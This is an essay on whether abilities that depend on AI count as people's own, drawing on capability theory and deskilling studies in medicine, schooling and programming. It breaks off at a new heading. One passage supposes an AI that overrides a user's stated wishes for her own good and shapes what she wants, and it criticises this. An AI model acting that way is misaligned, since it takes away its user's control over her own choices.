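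Writers on capabilities usually prefer general descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives being literate and being mobile as examples, and leaves it to each person whether to read street signs or the Koran, and whether to travel to China or stay put. This preference doesn't settle whether to describe abilities by their results, because "literate" specifies who does the work and "mobile", which is just as general, does not. A woman who goes everywhere by taxi is mobile, but a woman who has someone read everything aloud to her is not literate, even if she learns just as much.

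Nussbaum's list describes some capabilities as states and others as activities. Good health is a state, whether a doctor, a machine or good luck produced it. Critical reflection about one's life and participation in political choices are things a person has to do. Much of the verdict on the country therefore depends on whether the list words a capability as a state or an activity.

Those verbs can change meaning. Ratti and Graves point out that technology can alter what people take a capability to be, as social media have altered ideas about personal relationships. After decades of delegation, "planning one's life" might come to mean picking one of three plans on a screen. Everyone could then do it, and a survey would show no loss. To compare these people with their grandparents, a judge has to use the same meaning for both.

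### When the activity belongs in the description

To decide whether a description should include an activity or only its result, a judge can imagine a machine that delivers the result perfectly and never breaks down. If people would still be missing something they valued, the activity itself matters to them and belongs in the description. Otherwise, the activity is only a means, and describing the result is enough.

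Nearly everyone does long division only to get the answer. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give calculators for arithmetic and GPS for wayfinding as standard examples of supports that spare people mental labour, and they find that people typically welcome the relief. Patients, similarly, want the right diagnosis, and the result is enough for them. A perfect navigation system gives a commuter everything she wanted from a map, but it may not do so for a hill walker who enjoyed working out the route. The activity matters in her own life, but that is no reason to put map reading on a list for everybody.

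Planning one's life is different because part of it is deciding what would make that life good. Even if someone says she only wants a good life and does not care who plans it, no machine can give her "the life she chose" if she never chose. It might correctly predict her choice and give her the same job, house and friends she would have picked. She would still not have formed her own view of what was worth wanting, and Nussbaum describes practical reason as forming such a view.

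Government involves many tasks, and people do not value taking part in all of them. Few citizens would miss calculating their tax bills, as long as the bills were correct. But people who value self-government want to take part in deciding how heavily to tax the rich, even if a machine would reach the same decision. *The AI Bargain* (2026) cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning about "moral deskilling" and suggests that people might lose the capacity to deliberate to AI, as they lost map reading to GPS. The two losses may well come about in the same way, but they do not matter equally. Even perfectly accurate loan decisions would not satisfy Vallor's point about democracy, which is that people must be able to ask why a bank turned down their loan and contest the answer.

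An activity that is only a means can still matter if an important ability depends on it. Perhaps children who never do sums on paper grow up with no feeling for numbers, and so can't tell whether a proposed budget is absurd. Long division would then deserve protection because it helps people take part in politics. We would need experiments to find out whether this happens. If some other exercise worked as well, schools could drop long division without loss.

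### Writing as a hard case

Writing is hard to classify because people do it for different reasons. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses a language model to draft grant proposals and does not mind if he gets worse at writing them. The neuroscientist regards the proposals as a performance that the research economy requires, and he would rather spend the time on discoveries. That kind of writing is a means for him, so it is enough to describe the ability by its result.

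A letter of condolence is different because the widow who receives it already knows that people are sorry. She values it partly because a friend sat down and looked for the words, and a flawless letter from a machine would lack that. The woman in the country who has software write her letters so that she can garden loses nothing by delegating her correspondence with the tax office, but probably loses something if she also delegates her letters to her sister.

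Student essays are the hardest to classify, because writing them could be either a means to clear thinking or part of the thinking itself. Appiah says that the term paper teaches students to build an argument step by step, weigh evidence and find a voice, and that conversation is a poor substitute. If writing is only a means, people could give it up as long as they learned to think clearly some other way. But if nobody can hold a long argument in mind without writing it down, then some thinking consists in writing, and students who have their essays written for them also stop doing that thinking.

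History supports the first view to some extent. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus objects that writing will make people forgetful, and Appiah grants that he had a point. Bards used to memorise whole epics. But people argued about justice long before most of them could write, so the ability to reason cannot be the same as the ability to write. Still, Appiah credits writing with making jurisprudence and reliable history possible, and these involve arguments that probably nobody could have managed aloud. The judge should therefore treat everyday writing as a means and extended argument as something close to an activity that counts in itself. The gardener's neighbour can no longer compose a paragraph, but if he can still argue a case at a public meeting, he has lost much less than it seems.

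### The case for protecting fundamental skills

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 paper that draws on the philosophy of education, argues that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills", on which individual or collective autonomy rests. The paper uses this idea to explain why robot vacuum cleaners and pocket calculators look harmless, whereas it seems wrong to let a language model pick one's dates or write one's first academic essay. Fundamental skills include general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, and the skills that communities need to reach and maintain democratic decisions. The paper also counts capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition and value-based decision making.

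The paper's four arguments appeal to unhealthy dependence, the case of an electromagnetic pulse, the human value of autonomy and the right to an open future. An electromagnetic pulse could knock out electronics over a wide area and leave people with only their own skills. The right to an open future is a philosopher's term for a child's claim to reach adulthood with important choices still available. This right fits the example of the first essay well, because a student who never learns to argue has had some of her later choices made for her.

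The most damaging objection is that the electromagnetic pulse example supports protecting a different set of skills. If the machines stopped, people would urgently need to diagnose infections, find their way and grow food, and none of these is a fundamental skill in the paper's sense. The example also doesn't show that everyone needs these skills. Appiah observes that reserve skills often need only "exist somewhere in the system". The United States Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because it feared GPS jamming, and a few sailors who can use a sextant may be enough to keep a fleet on course. A similar reply can be made to the worry about unhealthy dependence if the danger is only that the machines might fail.

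The arguments from autonomy and an open future still hold against this objection. Nobody can rely on a specialist to work out what she wants from life in the way that a ship's crew can rely on one good navigator. Appiah agrees on this point, at least. He says that judgment, imagination and empathy "aren't backups; they're daily practices", and he thinks losing them would change who we are.

The theory is weaker where it relies on capacities that AI supposedly cannot simulate. If people should keep their moral judgment because machines have none, that reason disappears once a machine gives consistently good moral advice. Autonomy is a better reason because it would still apply however good the advice became.

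Even so, the value of autonomy does not show that people should follow the paper's recommendation to stop consulting language models about some important choices. People have always asked their friends whom to go out with, and most have still made up their own minds. A woman who asks an AI system the same question may be exercising her judgment or handing it over, depending on what she does with the answer.

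## Deciding whether an ability that depends on a machine is a person's own

A hospital patient on a nutrient drip gets nourishment from it, but she isn't feeding herself, and if she is unconscious she isn't doing anything. In 1993 the philosopher G. A. Cohen used cases like hers to argue that Sen had overlooked that some of what goods do for people is not something the people do or are able to do. Cohen agreed with Sen that it is a mistake to look only at the goods people own or the satisfaction they get. But babies get health and nourishment from goods without looking after themselves, and adults get health from sunlight or from living where there is no malaria.

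Cohen calls everything that goods do for people "midfare", because it comes between having goods and getting satisfaction from them. As Begon explains in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (2015), midfare includes people's capabilities, what they achieve by their own activity, and benefits that reach them without their taking part. Cohen thought Sen ignored these passive benefits and so had an "athletic" picture of well-being. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Pettit compares the people in such a picture to holidaymakers who rise early, walk hard, swim briskly and never lounge in the sun.

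The country that has relied on AI for decades has plenty of midfare, which is plainly good for its people. It is less clear whether a woman who depends on an AI system for a diagnosis, a letter or a route has the ability to get these things, or whether they simply come to her, as sunshine does.

### Being free without doing anything

Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism, and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. In his view, other people can make someone freer without any effort from her. He doesn't want to be mugged, so he thinks the police serve his liberty by preventing street crime, even though they are the ones in control. He takes the same view of public action that rids a region of malaria.

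Cohen found this notion of freedom too weak. He distinguished two things people value when they exercise freedom successfully, which are having the world turn out as they want and bringing this about themselves. If the world merely happens to suit someone, she is fortunate, but it is odd to call her freer. The country's people are very fortunate in this sense, but they may have rather little control over how the world turns out.

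The philosopher Serena Olsaretti also defended an unathletic reading of Sen. According to Begon, Olsaretti argues that a functioning improves a person's life only if the person endorses it, and that people are most likely to endorse what they have chosen freely and could have refused. But Olsaretti's standard for endorsement requires only that nobody forces the functioning on the person, and Begon objects that someone under hypnosis could meet it. If brainwashing were better than choice at getting people to endorse good things, Olsaretti's reason for giving them a choice would disappear. An AI system that knew its users well might be very good at getting them to like whatever it had arranged.

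Begon keeps the athletic idea of freedom, but she treats capabilities as goals for public policy, not as a definition of well-being. Draining a swamp may do people good even if nobody consulted them, so Cohen is right about passive benefits. But a government should consult them anyway, because it ought to respect them as people who can run their own lives. Freedom as a political goal therefore means control, and a person has control when things turn out a certain way because she prefers it. Getting rid of malaria is a means to the capability for good health, and Begon sees no need to call it a separate capability.

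Her answer will not persuade anyone who thinks governments should simply make people's lives go well, and she doesn't try to. But it helps someone judging the country, who can attribute people's good health to the machines and separately ask how much control people have over their treatment.

### Volunteers and servants

Pettit had written his paper to defend Sen, who replied in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001) that he felt "powerfully defended in some respects and engagingly challenged in others". The challenge concerned people who depend on others. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, quotes the three situations in which Sen imagined the same disabled woman. If nobody helps her, she cannot leave her house. If volunteers with goodwill always help her, she can go out whenever she likes. She can also do so if she has well-paid servants who must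 obey her.

Sen thinks the woman can move around freely with the volunteers, just as she can with the servants. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if she lives at the mercy of someone else's will, even if the other person is kind. On his view, the woman with volunteers is not free to move around. Sen objects that this puts her in the same class as the woman whom nobody helps, although only the woman with volunteers can go out.

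Pettit says the woman is free to choose between two options if her preference is "decisive", meaning that she gets what she prefers because she prefers it. She doesn't have to do everything for herself. An unconscious patient's preference is decisive if the doctors follow his known wishes, even though he makes no choice at the time. But a preference has to be decisive whatever its content. If a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, freedom would be too easy to get. For the same reason, Pettit argues, freedom can't depend on anybody's favour, or people could become free by learning to flatter their masters.

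He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He provides food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and flights to foreign hospitals, and he doesn't mind if people refuse them. Cohen was prepared to say that a person has access to anything he actually has, however he came by it. Pettit agrees that the subjects are much better off, but he denies that they have the capabilities, because nothing obliges the potentate to continue, however likely he is to do so. If the subjects could improve their prospects by fawning on his family, they might well do it, and most of us would find that repellent.

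Sen is right about what the disabled woman can do this afternoon. If she wants to see a film, she can go, and it would be strange to say she is no more able to than someone stuck at home. But if she wants to take a job across town, or has quarrelled with one of the volunteers, she has to wonder whether they will keep coming. Begon argues that people cannot freely pursue their own idea of a good life if they cannot count on the means to it, and are not respected as agents if they have to seek other people's goodwill. For anything that takes longer than an afternoon, Pettit and Begon have the better case. They can still say that she is more able than a woman with no help, since Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees.

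Qizilbash suggests that Sen could distinguish the volunteers from the servants without adopting Pettit's theory, because Sen already counts self-respect as a functioning and the woman may lose hers if she has to rely on volunteers. This works if she minds relying on them. A woman who didn't mind might keep her self-respect, but she would still have no way of getting to work if the volunteers lost interest.

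### When the servant is a machine

Begon remarks in a footnote that anyone uneasy about employing servants can imagine machines instead. How well the substitution works depends on who controls the machine.

An AI system that runs on the woman's own computer and does whatever she tells it closely resembles the servants, and is better in one way, because servants can resign. If she asks for a route to the hospital, she gets one, and if she changes her mind and asks for one to the cinema, she gets that instead. Her preference is decisive, and she doesn't depend on anyone else being in a good mood.

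But she can't control even an obedient machine if she can't tell whether it has done what she asked. Imagine a lord who cannot read and has a steward read his letters to him. The steward must obey, yet the lord will never know if he leaves out a paragraph. Begon requires choices to rest on knowledge of the relevant facts, and by that standard the lord has less control over his correspondence than he thinks. The woman can see whether a navigation system has brought her to the hospital, but with a diagnosis she is more like the lord. She could consult another AI system, which would help as long as it didn't make the same mistakes.

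If a company runs the system, it can close the woman's account, raise the price or switch the whole thing off, which makes her more like the potentate's subjects. The company's interest in her money is a better motive than a whim, but Pettit would not be satisfied with a high probability that this interest will last. He argues that citizens can control a government without choosing what it does if it fears their reaction, if activists press their case, or if the rules make the governors suffer when the governed do. A company might similarly fear losing its customers to a rival, or face consumer groups and a law that requires it to give notice and hear appeals. The more of these protections the woman has, the less she depends on the company's favour. If users start watching what they write about the company in case it closes their accounts, they are already doing something like fawning on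 the potentate.

Begon asks for more than protection against the withdrawal of services. She imagines another potentate, who sets up hospitals and schools and then hands them to an independent body he cannot influence. Pettit would call the potentate's subjects free, but Begon thinks they still lack an important freedom, because they had no say in establishing the services. She would want the country's people to decide together the terms on which AI systems run their hospitals, even if nobody could switch the systems off.

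An AI system that follows its own judgement of what is good for the user fails in another way. Suppose it orders the woman's groceries and sends vegetables whether she asks for vegetables or cake. When she wants vegetables she gets them, but not because she wants them. She is probably healthier as a result, and Cohen would rightly count that as a benefit. But she doesn't have the capability to decide what she eats.

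A woman who tells the system to be strict about cake still has some control if she can call it off next month. Her preference has what Pettit calls "virtual" control over events, because she leaves the arrangement alone while it suits her and would change it if it stopped suiting her. If she can't call off the system, she can't rely on getting the vegetables either. Pettit points out that whoever can stop people opting out of something good can presumably also stop them opting in.

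A user's right to dismiss the system is worth less if the system has shaped what she wants. Pettit's favourite example of dependence, which Qizilbash also discusses, is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do more or less as she pleases. At the end of the play she tells him that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. After decades with a system that chose her food, holidays and friends, a user might never want to dismiss it, and neither she nor a judge could easily tell whether this was because it had served her well.

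Pettit's test also depends on her having a preference that the machine can follow. Even a machine that always obeys her can't carry out her plan for her life if she has never formed one.

### Spectacles, wheelchairs and guardians

An ability can be a person's own even if it depends on a device. A woman who needs spectacles to read can still read. An unaided test, which measures performance without the machine, would record that she can't. That result would be accurate about her eyesight but misleading about what she can do in daily life. A combined capability has always included outside conditions, such as roads and polling stations, and it can include spectacles too.

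A wheelchair is a harder case because it does more of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a wheelchair user can go only where the chair can go, and that paying for it leaves her less money for everything else. But where there are ramps and lifts, the ability to get about is hers, even if a motor supplies all the force, because she steers. The share of the work that a machine does therefore can't settle whose ability it is. If the chair chose where she should go, she would be a passenger.

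Disability also shows that depending on a machine can be better than depending on people. Qizilbash reports Pettit's worry that a disabled person who desperately needs one particular helper will put up with petty interference and do whatever it takes to placate the helper. Nussbaum accepts dependence more readily, as part of every human life and, for some people, a lifelong condition. But she too suspects that people who are said to need care could sometimes manage by themselves if public spaces were better designed. Someone who can use a ramp, for example, doesn't have to thank a helper. Similarly, AI may give a blind man help he can command in place of help that depends on a neighbour's goodwill. If software reads his post to him, he no longer has to wait for her to call or let her see his bank statements.

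In *Capabilities for All?*, Begon (2017) objects that Nussbaum defines capabilities as opportunities to perform particular functionings, including some that certain people cannot perform or do not value. Begon would define them instead as opportunities to control central areas of one's life. By her definition, the blind man can control his correspondence without reading it with his own eyes. So can the gardener's neighbour, who can no longer compose a paragraph, as long as he decides what he wants to say and can tell whether his letters convey it.

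Nussbaum allows even more outside help in *Creating Capabilities*. She wants people with severe cognitive disabilities to have the same central capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them. If someone cannot make political choices at all, a guardian may vote on her behalf. This might seem to imply that an AI system could vote on behalf of everyone in a country without their losing their political capabilities.

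But Nussbaum makes this allowance for people who cannot develop the ability themselves and who, without a guardian, would have nobody to vote with their interests in mind. The country's citizens could presumably learn to follow a public question if someone taught them. If they had somehow become unable to learn, that would be a serious loss, and giving them a surrogate to remedy it would hardly show that they had lost nothing. A guardian should also answer to someone for how he acts, and a judge would have to find out whether the owner of an AI system does.

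### A notebook as part of the mind

Some philosophers say a device can belong to its user much more literally. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to write down everything he needs to know. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. In their view, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside.

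If that is right, an ability that depends on an AI system may be the user's own because the system is part of her mind. But Clark and Chalmers apply this only to some objects, such as Otto's notebook. Otto always has the notebook with him, gets information from it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. A list of telephone numbers that someone has saved on her phone largely meets these conditions. An AI system that works out a new diagnosis does not meet the last one, because the user has never considered that diagnosis.

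The trust condition causes a bigger problem. The more readily a woman accepts the system's answers, the better it qualifies as part of her mind, but if she never questions them, she has little control over the system. Otto has good reason to trust his notebook because he wrote it. If a company could rewrite the entries overnight, he would be foolish to trust them, but he might not notice the changes and go on trusting them anyway.

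The thesis is also controversial. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool does not become part of a mind just because someone's thinking depends on it. Someone judging the country doesn't need to settle this dispute, because people can lose parts of their minds as well as their possessions. Otto can no longer find the museum if someone takes his notebook, whether we call this theft or injury. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that could switch off part of its users' minds would bear more responsibility than one that only ran a service.

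### Secure functionings

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people need "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". Two men may both have a job and a home today, but one is worse off if his employer can end his contract at any time. He may lose the job, and even if he never does, he worries about it and finds it hard to plan. A capability set describes what is open to a person at one time, so it does not show this difference on its own.

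Wolff and de-Shalit are concerned with more kinds of danger than Pettit is. If a power cut disables the woman's navigation system, nobody has dominated her, so Pettit's theory gives no reason to object. The power cut still matters to Wolff and de-Shalit, because she can't find the hospital. They also point out that risks spread, so that someone who loses his job may then lose his home, his health and his friends. In the country, one breakdown could interrupt diagnosis, transport, correspondence and tax assessment at once, especially if the same company supplied them all.

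No functioning is perfectly secure, so one that depends on a machine should be compared with what people would have without the machine. The grandparents' village doctor went on holiday, fell ill and eventually retired. An AI system that fails for an hour a year may be much more reliable. But when the doctor was away, the doctor in the next village was usually still working, whereas an AI outage could affect both villages at once.

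### What to ask about the help

A judge can learn a lot by asking who can withdraw the help and on what grounds, whether the user can direct and check it, and whether she has a substitute for it. The table gives rough answers for several kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Who can withdraw it | Can she direct and check it? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Nobody, once she owns them | Yes | A spare pair |
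| Willing volunteers | Each volunteer, for any reason | Yes, if she dares to complain | Other volunteers, if there are any |
| Obedient AI on her own computer | Nobody, though it can break | She can direct it, but can check only what she understands | A copy, or another system |
| Obedient AI that a company runs | The company, within the law and its contract | The same, if the company lets her | A rival that does not use the same supplier |
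| AI that acts on its own view of her good | Whoever controls it, or the system itself | Only if she can overrule or dismiss it | Of little use unless she is free to switch |

If the woman can't direct the help at all, she is receiving a benefit, and the judge should not record it as a capability, however reliable it is. If she can direct it but someone else can withdraw it, she has the capability for now, and the judge should also record how easily she could lose it. Being unable to check the help matters more for a diagnosis than for a route to the hospital, because she will soon find out if the route is wrong.

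A substitute makes up for some of these weaknesses. A company has much less power over a woman who can switch to another provider, and a second opinion lets her check what she cannot judge for herself. But the substitute must still work when the original fails, so two services that run on the same company's machines should count as one. No company can switch off a paper map, but it is a substitute only if she can still read it.

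## Testing whether unused abilities survive

A theory of capability cannot establish whether a woman who has followed a navigation system for ten years can still read a map, because that is a question of fact. Nussbaum accepts that people may lose a skill they have no chance to use, and Claassen thinks people need to retrain their capabilities throughout their lives.

In the country that has relied on AI for decades, people have every opportunity to use their skills but don't. An unused muscle wastes whether the disuse is forced or chosen. If skills behave the same way, people can lose a capability by choosing not to use it, so even a judge who cares only about capabilities has to track functionings.

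### Three doctors who see no patients

In *On the Soul* (book II, chapter 5), Aristotle describes three people who all know grammar in some sense. The first has never studied it but can learn it because he is human. The second has learned it and can use it whenever he likes, if nothing outside him prevents it. The third is using it now to recognise a letter as an A. These levels correspond roughly to Nussbaum's basic capability, internal capability and functioning.

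Suppose that Anna, Beth and Clara all hold medical degrees and leave diagnosis to AI. Anna stopped seeing patients last month and could start again tomorrow. Beth was once just as good, but she has not examined anyone for twenty years. Clara studied with an AI system that made every diagnosis for her, so she never learned how. Anna has an unused ability, which puts her at Aristotle's middle level. Beth reached that level but has slipped some way back through skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through disuse. Clara has not yet reached it, because hers is a never-formed ability.

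Nobody could tell the three apart by watching them, because none of them diagnoses anyone. If a patient turned up, each would ask the machine and pass on the same good answer. But if an examiner tested them without the machine on the same twenty patients, Anna would do well and the other two would do badly.

That single test would still not distinguish Beth from Clara. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI and K₁ for what she can do unaided afterwards. The change is

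ΔK = K₁ − K₀

In an invented example, Anna diagnosed 17 patients correctly before and 17 now, Beth 17 before and 9 now, and Clara 5 before and 5 now. Beth's ΔK is −8, while Anna's and Clara's are both zero. Clara had little skill to lose, and her ΔK doesn't show how much she failed to learn because of AI. That shows up only when she is compared with a similar student who trained without AI and went from 5 to 17.

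Researchers need an earlier test result from the same people to show that an ability has decayed, and a comparable group that learned without AI to show that it never formed. Few studies have both, and newspapers tend to report all such studies as evidence that AI makes people lose their skills.

### What long disuse did before AI

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled results from 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then score below roughly 92% of people who had just finished training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. However, these results measure decline from the end of training, and someone who has practised for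 thirty years may forget more slowly than someone who has just passed a course.

Airline pilots are a better match for the country because they kept their jobs while a machine took over much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were sometimes rusty at scanning the instruments and flying by hand, but they could mostly still do both. They had more trouble with the mental work of keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next on the route, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who kept following the flight in their heads while the automation flew seemed to keep these mental skills better.

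Nobody knows how much skill each pilot had lost, because Casner and colleagues tested them after years of automation and had no earlier scores. Still, both studies suggest that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, which is worrying for the country because its most important abilities are mental.

A study of accountants comes closer still to the country's situation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes this 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. The accountants had used an automated system, which did not use AI, for more than ten years. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, although they had worked as accountants throughout. One group cannot show how common such losses are, but it does show that people can forget how to do part of a job while they are still working in it.

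### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 they introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they performed without it in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

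The doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This is a relative fall of about 21%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI's arrival from the effects of other changes at the same time. In Poland, the national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis, including colonoscopies with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The later patients were also slightly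 younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy.

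Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But the low rate could also be explained by the later patients having fewer adenomas, or by staff being rushed.

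Nearly half of the doctors' later colonoscopies were done without AI, which is another reason to doubt that they had forgotten anything. Three months of half-time practice seems unlikely to erase 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. If so, they resemble a driver who stops checking her mirrors because the car usually beeps, but who could still check them if reminded. This doesn't help the patient whose growth was missed, but a judge should count the ability as one that the doctors still had and were not fully using.

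### Colonoscopies in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of working with AI. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
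|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point in an analysis that adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI is gone.

Their trial fits that suggestion but doesn't establish it. They never tested the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they don't know whether there was a drop to recover from. The final phase also gave the doctors practice. A doctor who had become careless might have missed polyps in her first ten patients and returned to normal for the next ninety, which would hardly have changed the average. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their ordinary improvement could have hidden any loss, and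 three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skills therefore comes mostly from 19 people studied during one unusual winter.

### Students and programmers who didn't learn

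The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is much stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran such an experiment at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a guided tutor, a version of the chatbot that had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints but never the whole answer.

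| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| Chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with students who used a textbook, students who used the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. Students who used the tutor scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable difference on the exam. The tutor avoided the harm, but its users showed no sign of having learned more from the extra problems they solved.

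Students most often asked the chatbot for the answer, and its answers were right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues found little sign in the exam results that these mistakes had misled the students. They think the students used the chatbot as a crutch. The students who had used it did not believe they had learned less.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave their assistant, GPT-5, the correct solutions in advance so that it wouldn't give wrong answers. In their first experiment, American adults worked through twelve fraction problems with or without the assistant, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others. The comparison was flawed, though, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems,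 and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

The second experiment, with 667 people, began with a short test to exclude those who couldn't do simple fractions. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. Most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. These two groups had scored about the same on the initial test, but they chose how to use AI, so other differences may explain part of the gap between them.

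All of these adults could already do some fractions, and they would not have forgotten how in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just warmed up by doing eleven problems themselves. The people with AI had lost access to it without warning, and since their pay did not depend on their answers, they could skip a problem without losing pay. The experiment therefore measured willingness as well as ability, and Liu and colleagues regard giving up as part of the harm.

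Experienced professionals can fail to learn too. Lenharo describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers took a quiz after completing a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. Fan explains that the task involved a software library that was new to the engineers. The AI users had therefore learned less about an unfamiliar tool, rather than losing programming skills they already had. According to Fan, they also hadn't saved a significant amount of time.

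*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) shows how the timing of tests can help to distinguish failure to learn from forgetting. It compares 29 programming students who had AI with 26 who did not. The students with AI scored 89% on the task, against 69% for those without. On a quiz straight afterwards they scored 41%, against 53%, and two days later 39%, against 52%. Nearly the whole gap was there on the first quiz, which suggests that the students with AI had learned less. If they had learned as much but forgotten faster, the gap would have started small and grown. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI could recall a line of the code, compared with 48% of those with it.

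### People who learned more with AI

Some people learn from AI and keep what they have learned. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. On later tests taken without AI, the students who had used it scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and they kept that advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes think this is partly because AI reduced the time students spent writing, which left them more time to look things up. According to Fan, the students who gained most had asked AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

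*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during conversations. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and when the assistant broke down, those who had been using it kept some of the improvement. Breakdowns are a good natural test because nobody can prepare for them, but they are too short to show how the agents would have managed after a month without it.

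Trainee doctors may benefit as well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, it included only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned, so one unusually gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

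These results make it hard to believe that using AI in itself harms skills. A more promising explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, whatever the AI does. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. They did the work themselves, whereas the Turkish students often had AI do it for them.

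Fan warns that this explanation is still unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots, tutors and kinds of feedback, but not to amounts of thinking. A student can pay little attention to a tutor that gives only hints, or check a chatbot's complete answer line by line. Students who choose to check may already have been better students.

### How long researchers followed people

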